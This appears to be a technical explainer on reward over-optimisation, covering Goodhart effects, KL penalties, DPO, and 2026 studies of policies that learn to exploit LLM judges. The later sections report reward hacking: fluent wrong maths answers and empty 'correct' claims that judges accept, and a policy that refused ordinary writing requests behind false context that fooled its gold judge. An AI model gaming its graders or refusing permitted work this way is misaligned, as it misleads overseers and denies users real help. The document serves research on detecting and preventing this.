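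Noise of this kind never makes quality fall, however hard the developer selects, so any fall must have another cause. Even if the noise had nine times the variance of quality, quality would still rise by a tenth of each gain in score.

### Rare large errors

One possible cause is an error that is rare but very large. Suppose the grader in this example also has a bug that adds 20 points to one answer in 1,000, regardless of its quality. The table shows the average gains from keeping the highest-scoring sample:

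| Samples | KL (nats) | Score gain, noise only | Quality gain, noise only | Score gain with bug | Quality gain with bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 2.8 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 5.1 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 14.6 | 0.97 |

With 16 samples, the bug hardly matters. With 1,000, there is at least one affected answer 63% of the time, and it scores highest no matter how poor it is. Between 100 and 1,000 samples, the score nearly triples while the quality gain drops by 40%. At 10,000 samples, there are usually several affected answers to choose from, and the quality gain recovers slightly, to 1.06.

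If errors are heavy-tailed, quality doesn't recover, because there is always a rarer and larger error to find. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, answers selected for ever higher scores end up no better than average. If the errors are light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, quality keeps rising.

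El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, looked instead at the correlation between score and goal among the top-scoring options. They call the Goodhart effect weak when further selection is useless and strong when it does harm. Suppose quality has a maximum and answers are selected if they score above some bar. A poor answer then needs a larger error in its score than a good one to clear the bar. If errors follow an exponential distribution, poor and good answers clear it by the same amount on average, so the score carries no information about quality among the selected answers. If errors follow a power law, which has a heavier tail, poor answers tend to clear the bar by more, so the highest scores tend to belong to the worst of the selected answers.

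For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective to be. If the score and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, a developer should keep at least the top 49%. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is 14%, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. When errors are normally distributed, a developer can be much more selective. In the best-of-16 example, the correlation was only 0.71 and the developer kept one answer in 16, yet half of the score gain was real.

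### Errors that depend on the answer

If an LLM judge scores answers from 1 to 10, its errors can't be heavy-tailed, because no error can exceed 9 points. But the errors can still depend on the answer, and this can do more damage.

If the errors in a score are independent of quality, selecting for high scores can't lower average quality, however large the errors are. Among answers with the same error, a better one is always at least as likely to be selected as a worse one, so the selected answers are at least average. If optimisation makes a model worse, the errors must be related to quality or to something that affects it. For example, a judge might keep rewarding length after extra length has started to make answers worse.

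El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct an extreme case in which the score's errors have the same mean and variance at every level of quality, but very large errors are more common for bad answers. Selecting for the score can then reduce expected quality without limit, and an average error rate would not reveal the problem. Confident nonsense might produce such errors if a judge usually marks it down but occasionally mistakes it for expertise.

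### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao and colleagues measured how gold scores change as optimisation increases. These scores came from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which replaced human raters because human labels would have been too expensive. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The team kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

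The gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: gold gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods, and this β is unrelated to the coefficient β in DPO. The square root makes the curves easier to interpret, because noise alone would produce an almost straight line. In the noise-only columns of the table above, the quality gain is between 0.92 and 0.94 times d in every row. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute a reduced initial slope to the regressional effect, and the downward bend, which β controls, mainly to the extremal effect.

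The formulas also give the best stopping point. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gain of βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, best-of-n would peak with a gain of 1.25 at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. At 25 nats, the gain would be back to zero.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

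These curves are averages over many prompts, and individual prompts can look quite different. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 samples, the one with the highest score from a small proxy reward model was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The top-scoring sample out of 1,000 described a tornado, and its proxy score was almost four times as high, but its gold score was −0.34. The top-scoring sample out of 30,000 described a pothole, and its gold score of 0.55 was slightly higher than the sponge's.

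Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of β, so the gold score curved downwards less. More comparisons also helped, but the proxies were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons brought no improvement, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons clearly did. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores.

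Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same result, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other. The two methods' gold scores looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher.

The main weakness of this experiment is that its gold score came from another reward model of the same general design as the proxies. The experiment could not detect errors that the gold model shared with the proxies, or other ways the gold model departed from what people want. Lambert describes an earlier experiment that was closer to human judgment, in which Bai and colleagues (2022) split a preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against the first reward model and used the second as a test. After about 150,000 training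 samples, improvements on the first model's score stopped carrying over to the second's.

### What a KL penalty does

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, then varied the penalty in a separate experiment. With or without it, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A penalty made the policy settle at a smaller distance, so it affected the gold score much as stopping training early would. At any given distance, the penalty also raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold score, which widened the gap between them.

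Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings. According to Lambert, a stronger penalty does reduce over-optimisation at a given KL divergence, although the policy may take more steps to get there. Even if Gao and colleagues' result holds, a penalty is useful because stopping near the peak is much better than going past it, but the developer can't use it to locate the peak.

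With heavy-tailed errors, a KL penalty may not protect quality even this much. Suppose a grader mistakenly gives a million points to one answer in a billion. A policy that produces such answers one time in a million gains one point of average reward, with a KL divergence from the original model of about six millionths of a nat. Almost all of its answers are the same as before, so quality hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that, when rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Training may not find such a policy, however, and they think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow large.

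They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, the larger model's scores were approximately normal. They also searched for high-scoring strings, but found only very improbable ones with modest rewards. Producing the best of these strings 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised a policy's average reward by less than 0.03.

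This suggests that these reward models had light-tailed errors, but the favourable theorem also requires the errors to be independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues doubt holds in practice. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has. A developer can rule out heavy tails by using a bounded score, such as a mark out of ten, but this doesn't remove errors that depend on the answer.

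### The same curve under DPO

DPO over-optimises too, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO with IPO and SLiC, which use the same log-ratios in different loss functions, and tried seven values of the coefficient β for each method. The gold score was each model's win rate against the dataset's summaries, as judged by GPT-4.

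As the models moved further from their starting point, win rates rose and then fell under all three methods. With weak regularisation, most runs peaked after a quarter of the data and got worse as training continued. A developer who makes one full pass through the data could therefore end up well past the best checkpoint. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated soonest. IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the chosen and rejected responses, was less prone to this decline, and the largest model trained with it declined little or not at all.

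Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about as well as Gao's formula, so the results are stronger evidence that the win rate rises and then falls than that it follows the exact formula.

The decline didn't show up in the usual training statistics. Under DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the share of pairs the model ranked correctly had much relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline. As the chosen responses became less likely, the win rate first improved and then worsened, so the likelihood displacement described earlier seems to accompany useful learning up to a point.

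Rafailov and colleagues argue that the decline happens because many policies fit a finite set of preference pairs equally well. Some of these policies put most of their probability on responses that no grader has seen, as in the earlier example with responses A, B and C. In a small simulation with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to unseen sequences. This failure resembles the extremal effect, but under DPO nobody scores the new text.

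Later work explains why the KL penalty built into DPO doesn't prevent this. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, start with an approximation of the loss for a small difference ρ between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses:

loss ≈ log 2 − βρ/2 + β²ρ²/8

The middle term pushes the two responses apart, and the last term counteracts this. If the responses come from the current policy, the last term has the same average effect as a KL penalty, apart from a constant factor. In ordinary DPO, however, the responses come from a fixed dataset. Once the policy has moved towards other responses, the last term still measures change only on the old ones, so it no longer limits change on the responses the policy now produces.

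Nguyen and colleagues' remedy is to weight each pair by the current probability of its two responses divided by their probability under the starting model, up to a cap. Pairs that the policy would no longer generate therefore count for less. They tested this on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, again with Reddit summaries but with a reward model as the gold standard. With weak regularisation, ordinary DPO and most of the alternatives peaked after 30–40% of the data. The weighted version improved or held steady through two passes, and settled at a KL divergence of about 30 nats. On a dataset of conversations with an assistant, GPT-4 judged its responses better than the dataset's preferred ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO.

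Part of the weighting's benefit comes from an effect like early stopping, a comparison Nguyen and colleagues also make. As the responses in the dataset become less likely, their weights shrink and the model learns less from them. The weighting takes little compute and needs no gold score to decide when to stop, but it doesn't correct any labels. On AlpacaEval 2, it scored 6.3%, compared with 5.8% for DPO and 6.9% for a pessimistic objective, which penalises uncertain rewards or large departures more strongly.

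Drawing fresh pairs from the current policy avoids relying on an outdated dataset, but the judge's errors remain. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports one such experiment with an LLM judge, in which the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501.

### How far the data allow a policy to move

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they had no simple formula for how much. A formula came in September 2026, when Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved a limit that depends on both the amount of preference data and the KL budget:

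quality gain ≤ s √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here s is the standard deviation of response quality, K is the KL budget in nats, and M is the number of comparisons. The fraction p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and it represents how well comparisons from one prompt carry over to another. Ignoring constants, the gain grows as the square root of min(log M, K).

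The proof combines two limits, one of which comes from the KL budget. Shifting the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation s by g requires a KL divergence of at least g²/(2s²) nats, so K nats allow an improvement of at most s√(2K). In the best-of-16 example, 1.84 nats allow a gain of at most 1.92, and selecting with a perfect grader gained 1.77.

The amount of data sets the other limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other response, so the policy can't do better than pick the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of that many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. With p equal to 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises this limit from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations, a 37% increase for 500 times as much data.

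Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can come close to the limit by choosing about √(2M) responses and comparing every pair of them, which ranks them all. When the KL budget and the number of relevant comparisons are both large, the result is within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound. This also holds with noisy labels if the noise follows the Bradley-Terry model.

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to assign the gold scores. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed 300 pairs per prompt. They then trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. To optimise against each proxy, they used best-of-n and a calculation that approximates the best policy under a KL penalty, on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. They increased the amount of optimisation and recorded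 the highest gold score reached with each proxy.

A curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks when the labels always matched the gold scores. When random noise changed a third of the labels, it explained 95% to 96%. Curves linear in M or √M fitted much worse, so the experiment gives good evidence that returns diminish sharply as M grows.

The evidence for the square root is weaker. With noiseless labels, log M alone explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, and √(log M) explained 99.2%. √(log M) had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better.

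Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement may come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons. Their experiments used no human labels, and they selected or reweighted existing responses without training a policy.

They advise increasing the KL budget in proportion to log(pM). A smaller budget leaves information in the data unused, while a larger one risks over-optimisation. The bound levels off and does not predict a fall, so the warning about larger budgets rests on experiments like Gao's. If p is 0.01, 100,000 comparisons correspond to about 7.6 nats, and doubling the data adds only 0.7. But a developer doesn't know p, and if it were 0.001, the same 100,000 comparisons would correspond to 5.3 nats. The advice therefore covers how a budget should grow with more data,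 but the developer still has to find the initial budget by measuring quality with something other than the training score.

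## How a model in training comes to exploit its judge

The curves in the previous section show quality falling while the score keeps rising, but not what kind of answer the model has learned to write. Mathematics is a good subject for studying this, because researchers can keep an answer key out of training and use it to identify the judge's wrong verdicts.

A judge without the answer key sees only a problem and a solution. Unless it works out the answer itself, it can only assess whether the solution looks right, and some wrong solutions do. The share of wrong answers that a judge accepts is its false-positive rate. Suppose a model writes two wrong solutions to a problem, one that trails off and one that ends neatly in a wrong number, and the judge accepts only the neat one. Training then makes the neat solution more likely. This update carries no information about the right answer, because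 neither solution contained it. After many such updates, the model still gets the problem wrong, but the judge accepts its wrong solutions more often.

A model can come to exploit its judge without a plan or any knowledge of the judge. It only has to produce the kind of wrong answer the judge accepts occasionally, since training can reward only answers that some model has written.

### Training on self-judged answers

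In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had one model write solutions to grade-school maths problems, judge them, and learn from its own verdicts through DPO. The main experiment used Qwen3-4B with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, which kept accuracy at about 21% and left many wrong answers for training to work on.

In each round, the model answered 128 training questions four times each. It then judged its own answers, scoring each from 0 to 1, and Zhou counted a score of 0.5 or more as acceptance. Each preference pair used an accepted answer as the chosen response and a rejected answer to the same question as the rejected one. On the 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy, which Zhou measured by comparing final answers with the answer key, went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

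In Zhou's figures, the judge accepted 96% of the correct test answers and 65% of the wrong ones before training. Few of the answers were correct, so about 72% of those it accepted were wrong, as were 97% of those it rejected. Most preference pairs therefore probably matched a wrong answer the judge accepted with a wrong answer it rejected, and the model learned from them how the two kinds of error differ.

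The judge may have become more lenient, since it was the same model as the policy. To rule out this explanation, Zhou had the original, untrained model judge the trained model's wrong answers. It accepted 89% of them, up from 65%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 44% to 93%, so the judge that was strictest at the start accepted the most by the end. The new errors were tidy and shorter on average than the old ones, but the arithmetic was wrong.

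DPO itself did not cause the problem either. In a control run, Zhou labelled the answers using the answer key instead of the judge. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the difference between pass rate and accuracy barely changed. In the corresponding run with the judge's labels, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat.

Whether a model learns to exploit its judge also depends partly on chance. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs out of five, with no significant change in accuracy. The other two runs, which differed only in their random seeds, showed no such rise. A developer who tries a recipe once and sees no exploitation therefore can't conclude that the recipe is safe.

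### A limit on the gap

Zhou calls the pass rate minus the accuracy the judge–truth gap. Let a be the model's accuracy, t the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and f its false-positive rate. The judge passes a share t of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones, so

pass rate = a·t + (1 − a)·f

Subtracting the accuracy gives

gap = (1 − a)·f − a·(1 − t) ≤ 1 − a

The inequality holds because f can't exceed 1 and the subtracted term can't be negative. Before training, the main experiment had a gap of 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or about 51 points. At that accuracy, the gap could reach at most 79 points, and training raised it to 73.5.

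Zhou describes this bound as falsifiable, but no experiment could violate it, because it only restates that a pass rate can't exceed 100%. The experiments do show how close training gets to the limit:

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
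| Qwen3-4B, reasoning on | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

A model that is usually right has few errors to disguise, so the risk that it will learn to exploit the judge is greatest on tasks it mostly fails, which are often the ones developers most want to improve.

Zhou estimates the risk before training by multiplying the share of wrong answers by the false-positive rate, which gives the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted. For Qwen3-4B with reasoning off, this risk score is 0.79 × 0.65, or 0.51. A Llama model that judged its own answers more strictly, with a false-positive rate of 13%, had a lower score and showed weaker exploitation.

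### Why other judges accept the same errors

If the model had learned only the quirks of its own judge, a different judge would catch the errors. Zhou tested this by having other models score the same wrong answers, without training against them:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used in training | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
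| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 44% | 55% |

The panel accepted an answer only if all three members did. It still accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers over three runs, and 55% in its best run.

Shared mistakes explain only part of this. Before training, the panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers, while three judges with the same false-positive rates but independent errors would have unanimously accepted about 24%. After training, the panel accepted 55%, and independent judges with the new false-positive rates would have accepted about 47%, because each member was by then accepting so many wrong answers on its own.

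Zhou also argues that no voting rule can solve the problem if all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Training that makes wrong answers more plausible then raises every judge's acceptance rate, and so the panel's, whether the rule requires one vote, a majority or unanimity. Real judges differ somewhat, and Llama's false-positive rate rose by only 9 points, compared with 25 for the judge used in training.

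When Zhou rewarded the model only for answers that all three judges on the panel accepted, the panel's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 73%, while true accuracy didn't change. Qwen3-14B, which wasn't used in that training, also accepted more of the wrong answers, up from 56% to 85%.

### Making the judge answer first

Telling a judge to check the answer more carefully did little. Zhou instructed Qwen3-4B to solve each problem itself and reject the proposed answer if uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing it with the proposed one, and to accept only a match. Its false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though it could see the proposed answer throughout. The same change cut Llama-3.1-8B's rate to 3.5%.

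A judge that works independently and accepts only exact matches passes a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems on its own, so independent checking could have passed at most about 7% of the wrong answers. The actual rate was 71.9%, so the proposed answer must have influenced the verdict, despite the instruction to solve the problem separately. Some of the improvement may also come from letting the judge work through the problem, because the ordinary prompt asked only for a short structured verdict.

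Zhou also trained with a stricter judge, which solved each problem without seeing the proposed answer. Across three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so training had no false positives to reinforce. This prevented the model from exploiting the judge, but the model's accuracy stayed roughly flat.

The method depends on a judge that can solve the task. The judge in the main experiment could, since the policy was inaccurate only because Zhou had switched off its reasoning. In another experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs for each programming problem, and a judge picked one without running any of them. When the model judged its own programs, the judge–truth gap among the selected programs was 59 points. Making this judge write its own solution first raised the gap to 64 points, because most of its solutions were wrong. With an 8-billion-parameter judge,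 the same change lowered the gap from 38 points to 23.

It also requires an answer that can be matched exactly. Two good explanations of fixed-rate mortgages may share hardly any sentences, so a judge can't accept or reject an explanation by checking whether it matches one the judge wrote.

### How much the judge's strength matters

Zhou's main experiment used one model as both policy and judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used reinforcement learning to train a policy against separate, frozen judges. Wang used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes several answers to each prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

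Wang trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school maths problems, using eight judges in 12 combinations. The judges saw no answer key, and the reward was based on how strongly a judge favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct. The smaller policy started with an accuracy of 33% on 200 test problems. After 150 steps, its results were:

| Judge | Judge's AUC | Policy's accuracy | Answers accepted, before → after | Fooled fraction |
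|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 33% | 47% → 58% | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 25% | 57% → 91% | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 30% | 60% → 88% | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 21% | 59% → 94% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 11% | 60% → 91% | 0.83 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.76 | 2% | 62% → 100% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 9% | 68% → 100% | 0.98 |

AUC measures how well the judge separated the policy's right answers from its wrong ones before training. It is the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The fooled fraction, averaged over steps 101–150, measures how far the false-positive rate moved from its starting value towards 100%. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rate rose from 16% to 47%, a fooled fraction of 37%.

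Acceptance rose in all 11 combinations for which Wang recorded it. Average test accuracy never rose by more than 4 points in any of the 12 combinations, and it collapsed with weak judges. The policy trained with OLMo 2 1B ended with a judge–truth gap of about 98 points, although its starting accuracy would have suggested that the gap couldn't exceed 67. A developer can therefore rely on a limit calculated before training only if accuracy doesn't fall.

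The judge's reward was clearly why the larger policy failed to improve. When Wang rewarded that policy for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which could have been chance, so the short training recipe may not have been able to improve it whatever the reward.

Someone watching only the training answers could easily have overestimated how much the larger policy had learned. After 50 steps with the Qwen2.5 3B judge, the policy's randomly sampled answers to the test problems were 23 points more accurate. But when the policy always took the most likely next token, accuracy rose by only 3.5 points, which is within the range of chance. Training had mostly concentrated the samples on answers that the policy already favoured. The same early rise in sampled accuracy appeared when the reward came from the answer key, so it is not a sign of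 exploitation.

The accepted errors looked like ordinary mistakes. Wang examined 220 of them with the help of a language model and found that 127 set up the problem incorrectly and 54 contained an arithmetic slip. One was correct until the last step, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31.

Judges with a higher AUC tended to have a lower fooled fraction, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each family, the larger judge also did better. Across families, size predicted the fooled fraction poorly, since judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.37 to 0.85.

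A competing explanation is that exploitation depends on how capable the judge is relative to the policy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report supporting evidence in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class with the weaker Flash Lite as a frozen judge. Accuracy on competition-style maths problems rose to an early peak of 72.6%, below the 77.3% the policy reached with an answer key, then fell while the reward kept rising. With a still weaker judge, exploitation came sooner. But this result fits both explanations, because weakening the judge lowers both its own ability and its ability relative to the policy.

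Wang tried to separate them by comparing combinations. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger advantage over the small policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger one. If relative ability determined how quickly a policy exploits its judge, the small policy should have taken at least as long to exploit the 3B judge as the larger policy took to exploit the 7B judge. Instead, it reached the threshold that Wang had fixed in advance 3.5 times sooner, and a second such comparison went in the same direction.

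The design still can't settle whether the judge's AUC or the capability gap better predicts the fooled fraction. Wang calculated the gap from the judge's AUC and the policy's starting accuracy, both converted to log-odds. Because there were only two policies, the gap is the judge's log-odds minus one of two nearly fixed numbers, so AUC and the gap mostly rise and fall together. The difference between their correlations with the fooled fraction had an interval from −0.95 to 0.00. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. Wang therefore did not test the case that worried Kenton and colleagues, a judge clearly weaker than the model it oversees.

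### Which flaw a model finds first

Some exploits contain no mathematics. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied 14 kinds of empty response, such as meaningless text or a bare claim of correctness. The judges they tested on the policy's ordinary answers were 93% to 99% accurate. But even with a reference answer to compare with, several judges accepted certain empty responses on most problems.

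Lyu and colleagues predicted which flaw a model would exploit from two quantities that a developer can measure before training:

exposure = responses per step × share that show the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

In one run, the policy wrote 256 responses per step. One empty pattern appeared in 2.1% of responses and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, so its exposure was about 3.3 rewarded responses per step. The judge accepted another pattern 90% of the time, but it appeared in only 0.6% of responses, so its exposure was about 1.4. The policy exploited the more common pattern first, by step 60, despite its lower acceptance rate.

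The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, rarely produced such responses on its own, with only 19 of some 175,000 samples matching any of the patterns. Lyu and colleagues therefore added each pattern to the fine-tuning data at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%, rotating the rates so that every pattern received each rate once. They then ran GRPO for 300 steps against seven judges. They counted a pattern as exploited once the rate of wrong but accepted responses of that kind had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests.

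Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six runs and was the policy's most common pattern in only two. Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions before ten further runs. Exposure predicted the right pattern in all six runs that started with just two patterns in the fine-tuning data, and in three of the four where a rule blocked one pattern.

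Exposure also helps explain why a more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. A judge that earlier researchers had fine-tuned to check maths answers was 97.9% accurate on ordinary responses, compared with 93.3% for the original model. But it accepted two of the empty patterns on more than 60% of problems, while the original model accepted them on 13% and 37%. Policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems and the original in one. The accuracy test didn't reveal this weakness because its answers seldom included the patterns that fooled the judge.

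All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the starting policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. Much of this is because GRPO gives an accepted response a larger advantage when fewer responses in its group are accepted. Suppose the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 otherwise. If an empty response is the only one accepted in a group of eight, its advantage is about 2.5. On an easier problem where the judge accepts six of the eight, including an empty response, the empty response has an advantage of only 0.5, and training also reinforces the other five accepted answers. In the actual runs, an accepted exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

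Rejected responses matter too, since their advantage is negative. A pattern gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. The vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of responses to hard problems and 65% of responses to easy ones. An empty response that passes half the time is therefore better than average on a hard problem and worse than average on an easy one. (The two sets of problems also came from different sources in different proportions, so difficulty may not be the only cause.)

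This comparison with the rest of the group can also change which exploit dominates. Once one exploit fills most of each group, it no longer gains much from being accepted, because nearly all the answers are alike. A pattern that the judge accepts more often can then overtake it, as long as the policy still produces that pattern sometimes. This happened in six runs, and each time the later pattern had the higher false-positive rate. Exposure measured at the start predicts the first exploit, but not the one that remains at the end.

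Blocking a single pattern delayed exploitation only slightly. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues rejected the pattern the policy had exploited before. The policy exploited a different one instead, only 10 steps later than it had exploited the original in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

The study covers one small policy, and seeding made the patterns far more common than they would naturally be. Its predictions also covered only patterns the researchers already knew. The fluent wrong answers in Wang's and Zhou's experiments are harder to list in advance. Zhou's cruder risk score treats all wrong answers as one pattern and multiplies that pattern's frequency by the judge's false-positive rate.

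### When the trusted judge accepts the exploit too

Open-ended writing has no answer key, so researchers often rely on a stronger judge to detect exploitation. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. It scored responses to a wide range of prompts on a scale from 0 to 9, and the team trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others were trained on the gold judge's reasoning and reasoned before scoring. The team then trained three policies against each judge with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

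With the judges that didn't reason, the gold score rose and then fell, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Most policies eventually received the maximum score from their training judge. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the decline, but even the largest, with 14 billion parameters, didn't prevent it. Neither did a KL penalty at any of four strengths.

With the reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising along with the training score, slowly at first and then much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps. But when Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained this way, they found that every one refused an ordinary writing request and surrounded the refusal with false context that made it look correct. gpt-oss-120b gave these outputs high scores.

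The judge's instructions already included a warning about text designed to win a high score, because earlier trials had produced such text. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions to target this strategy specifically, but the gold judge still didn't detect it.

The policy also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares pairs of responses. On creative writing it scored 89.6% against a Gemini 2.0 Flash baseline, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts. OpenAI's o3, a far more capable model, scored 92.4% and 86.8%. The benchmark differed from training in its prompts, judge and form of comparison, but gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI and may share weaknesses.

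Agreement with the gold judge on ordinary responses did not predict these results. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14B judge that didn't reason scored 87.8, and the 4B reasoning judge scored 85.9. Another 4B reasoning judge, trained without the gold judge's reasoning, scored 85.1. Policies trained with this judge exploited it in the usual way, and their gold scores declined.

A likely explanation is that a judge trained on the gold judge's reasoning also acquires some of its weaknesses, so an exploit that works on the smaller judge also works on the larger one. Policies reached lower gold scores when Liu and colleagues trained the 8B judges on shorter reasoning, averaging 43 or 200 tokens instead of 982. The training judge that led to the highest gold scores also led to the most broadly effective deception.

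As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, the scores didn't show the problem, but here reading a few outputs did. The extreme results also depended on the policy. The two Qwen policies reached different levels on Arena-Hard, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models.

### What carries over to fixed preference pairs

Only Zhou trained with DPO, using preference pairs from the model in training. Wang, Lyu and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues used GRPO, and Kenton and colleagues used a proprietary reinforcement learning algorithm.

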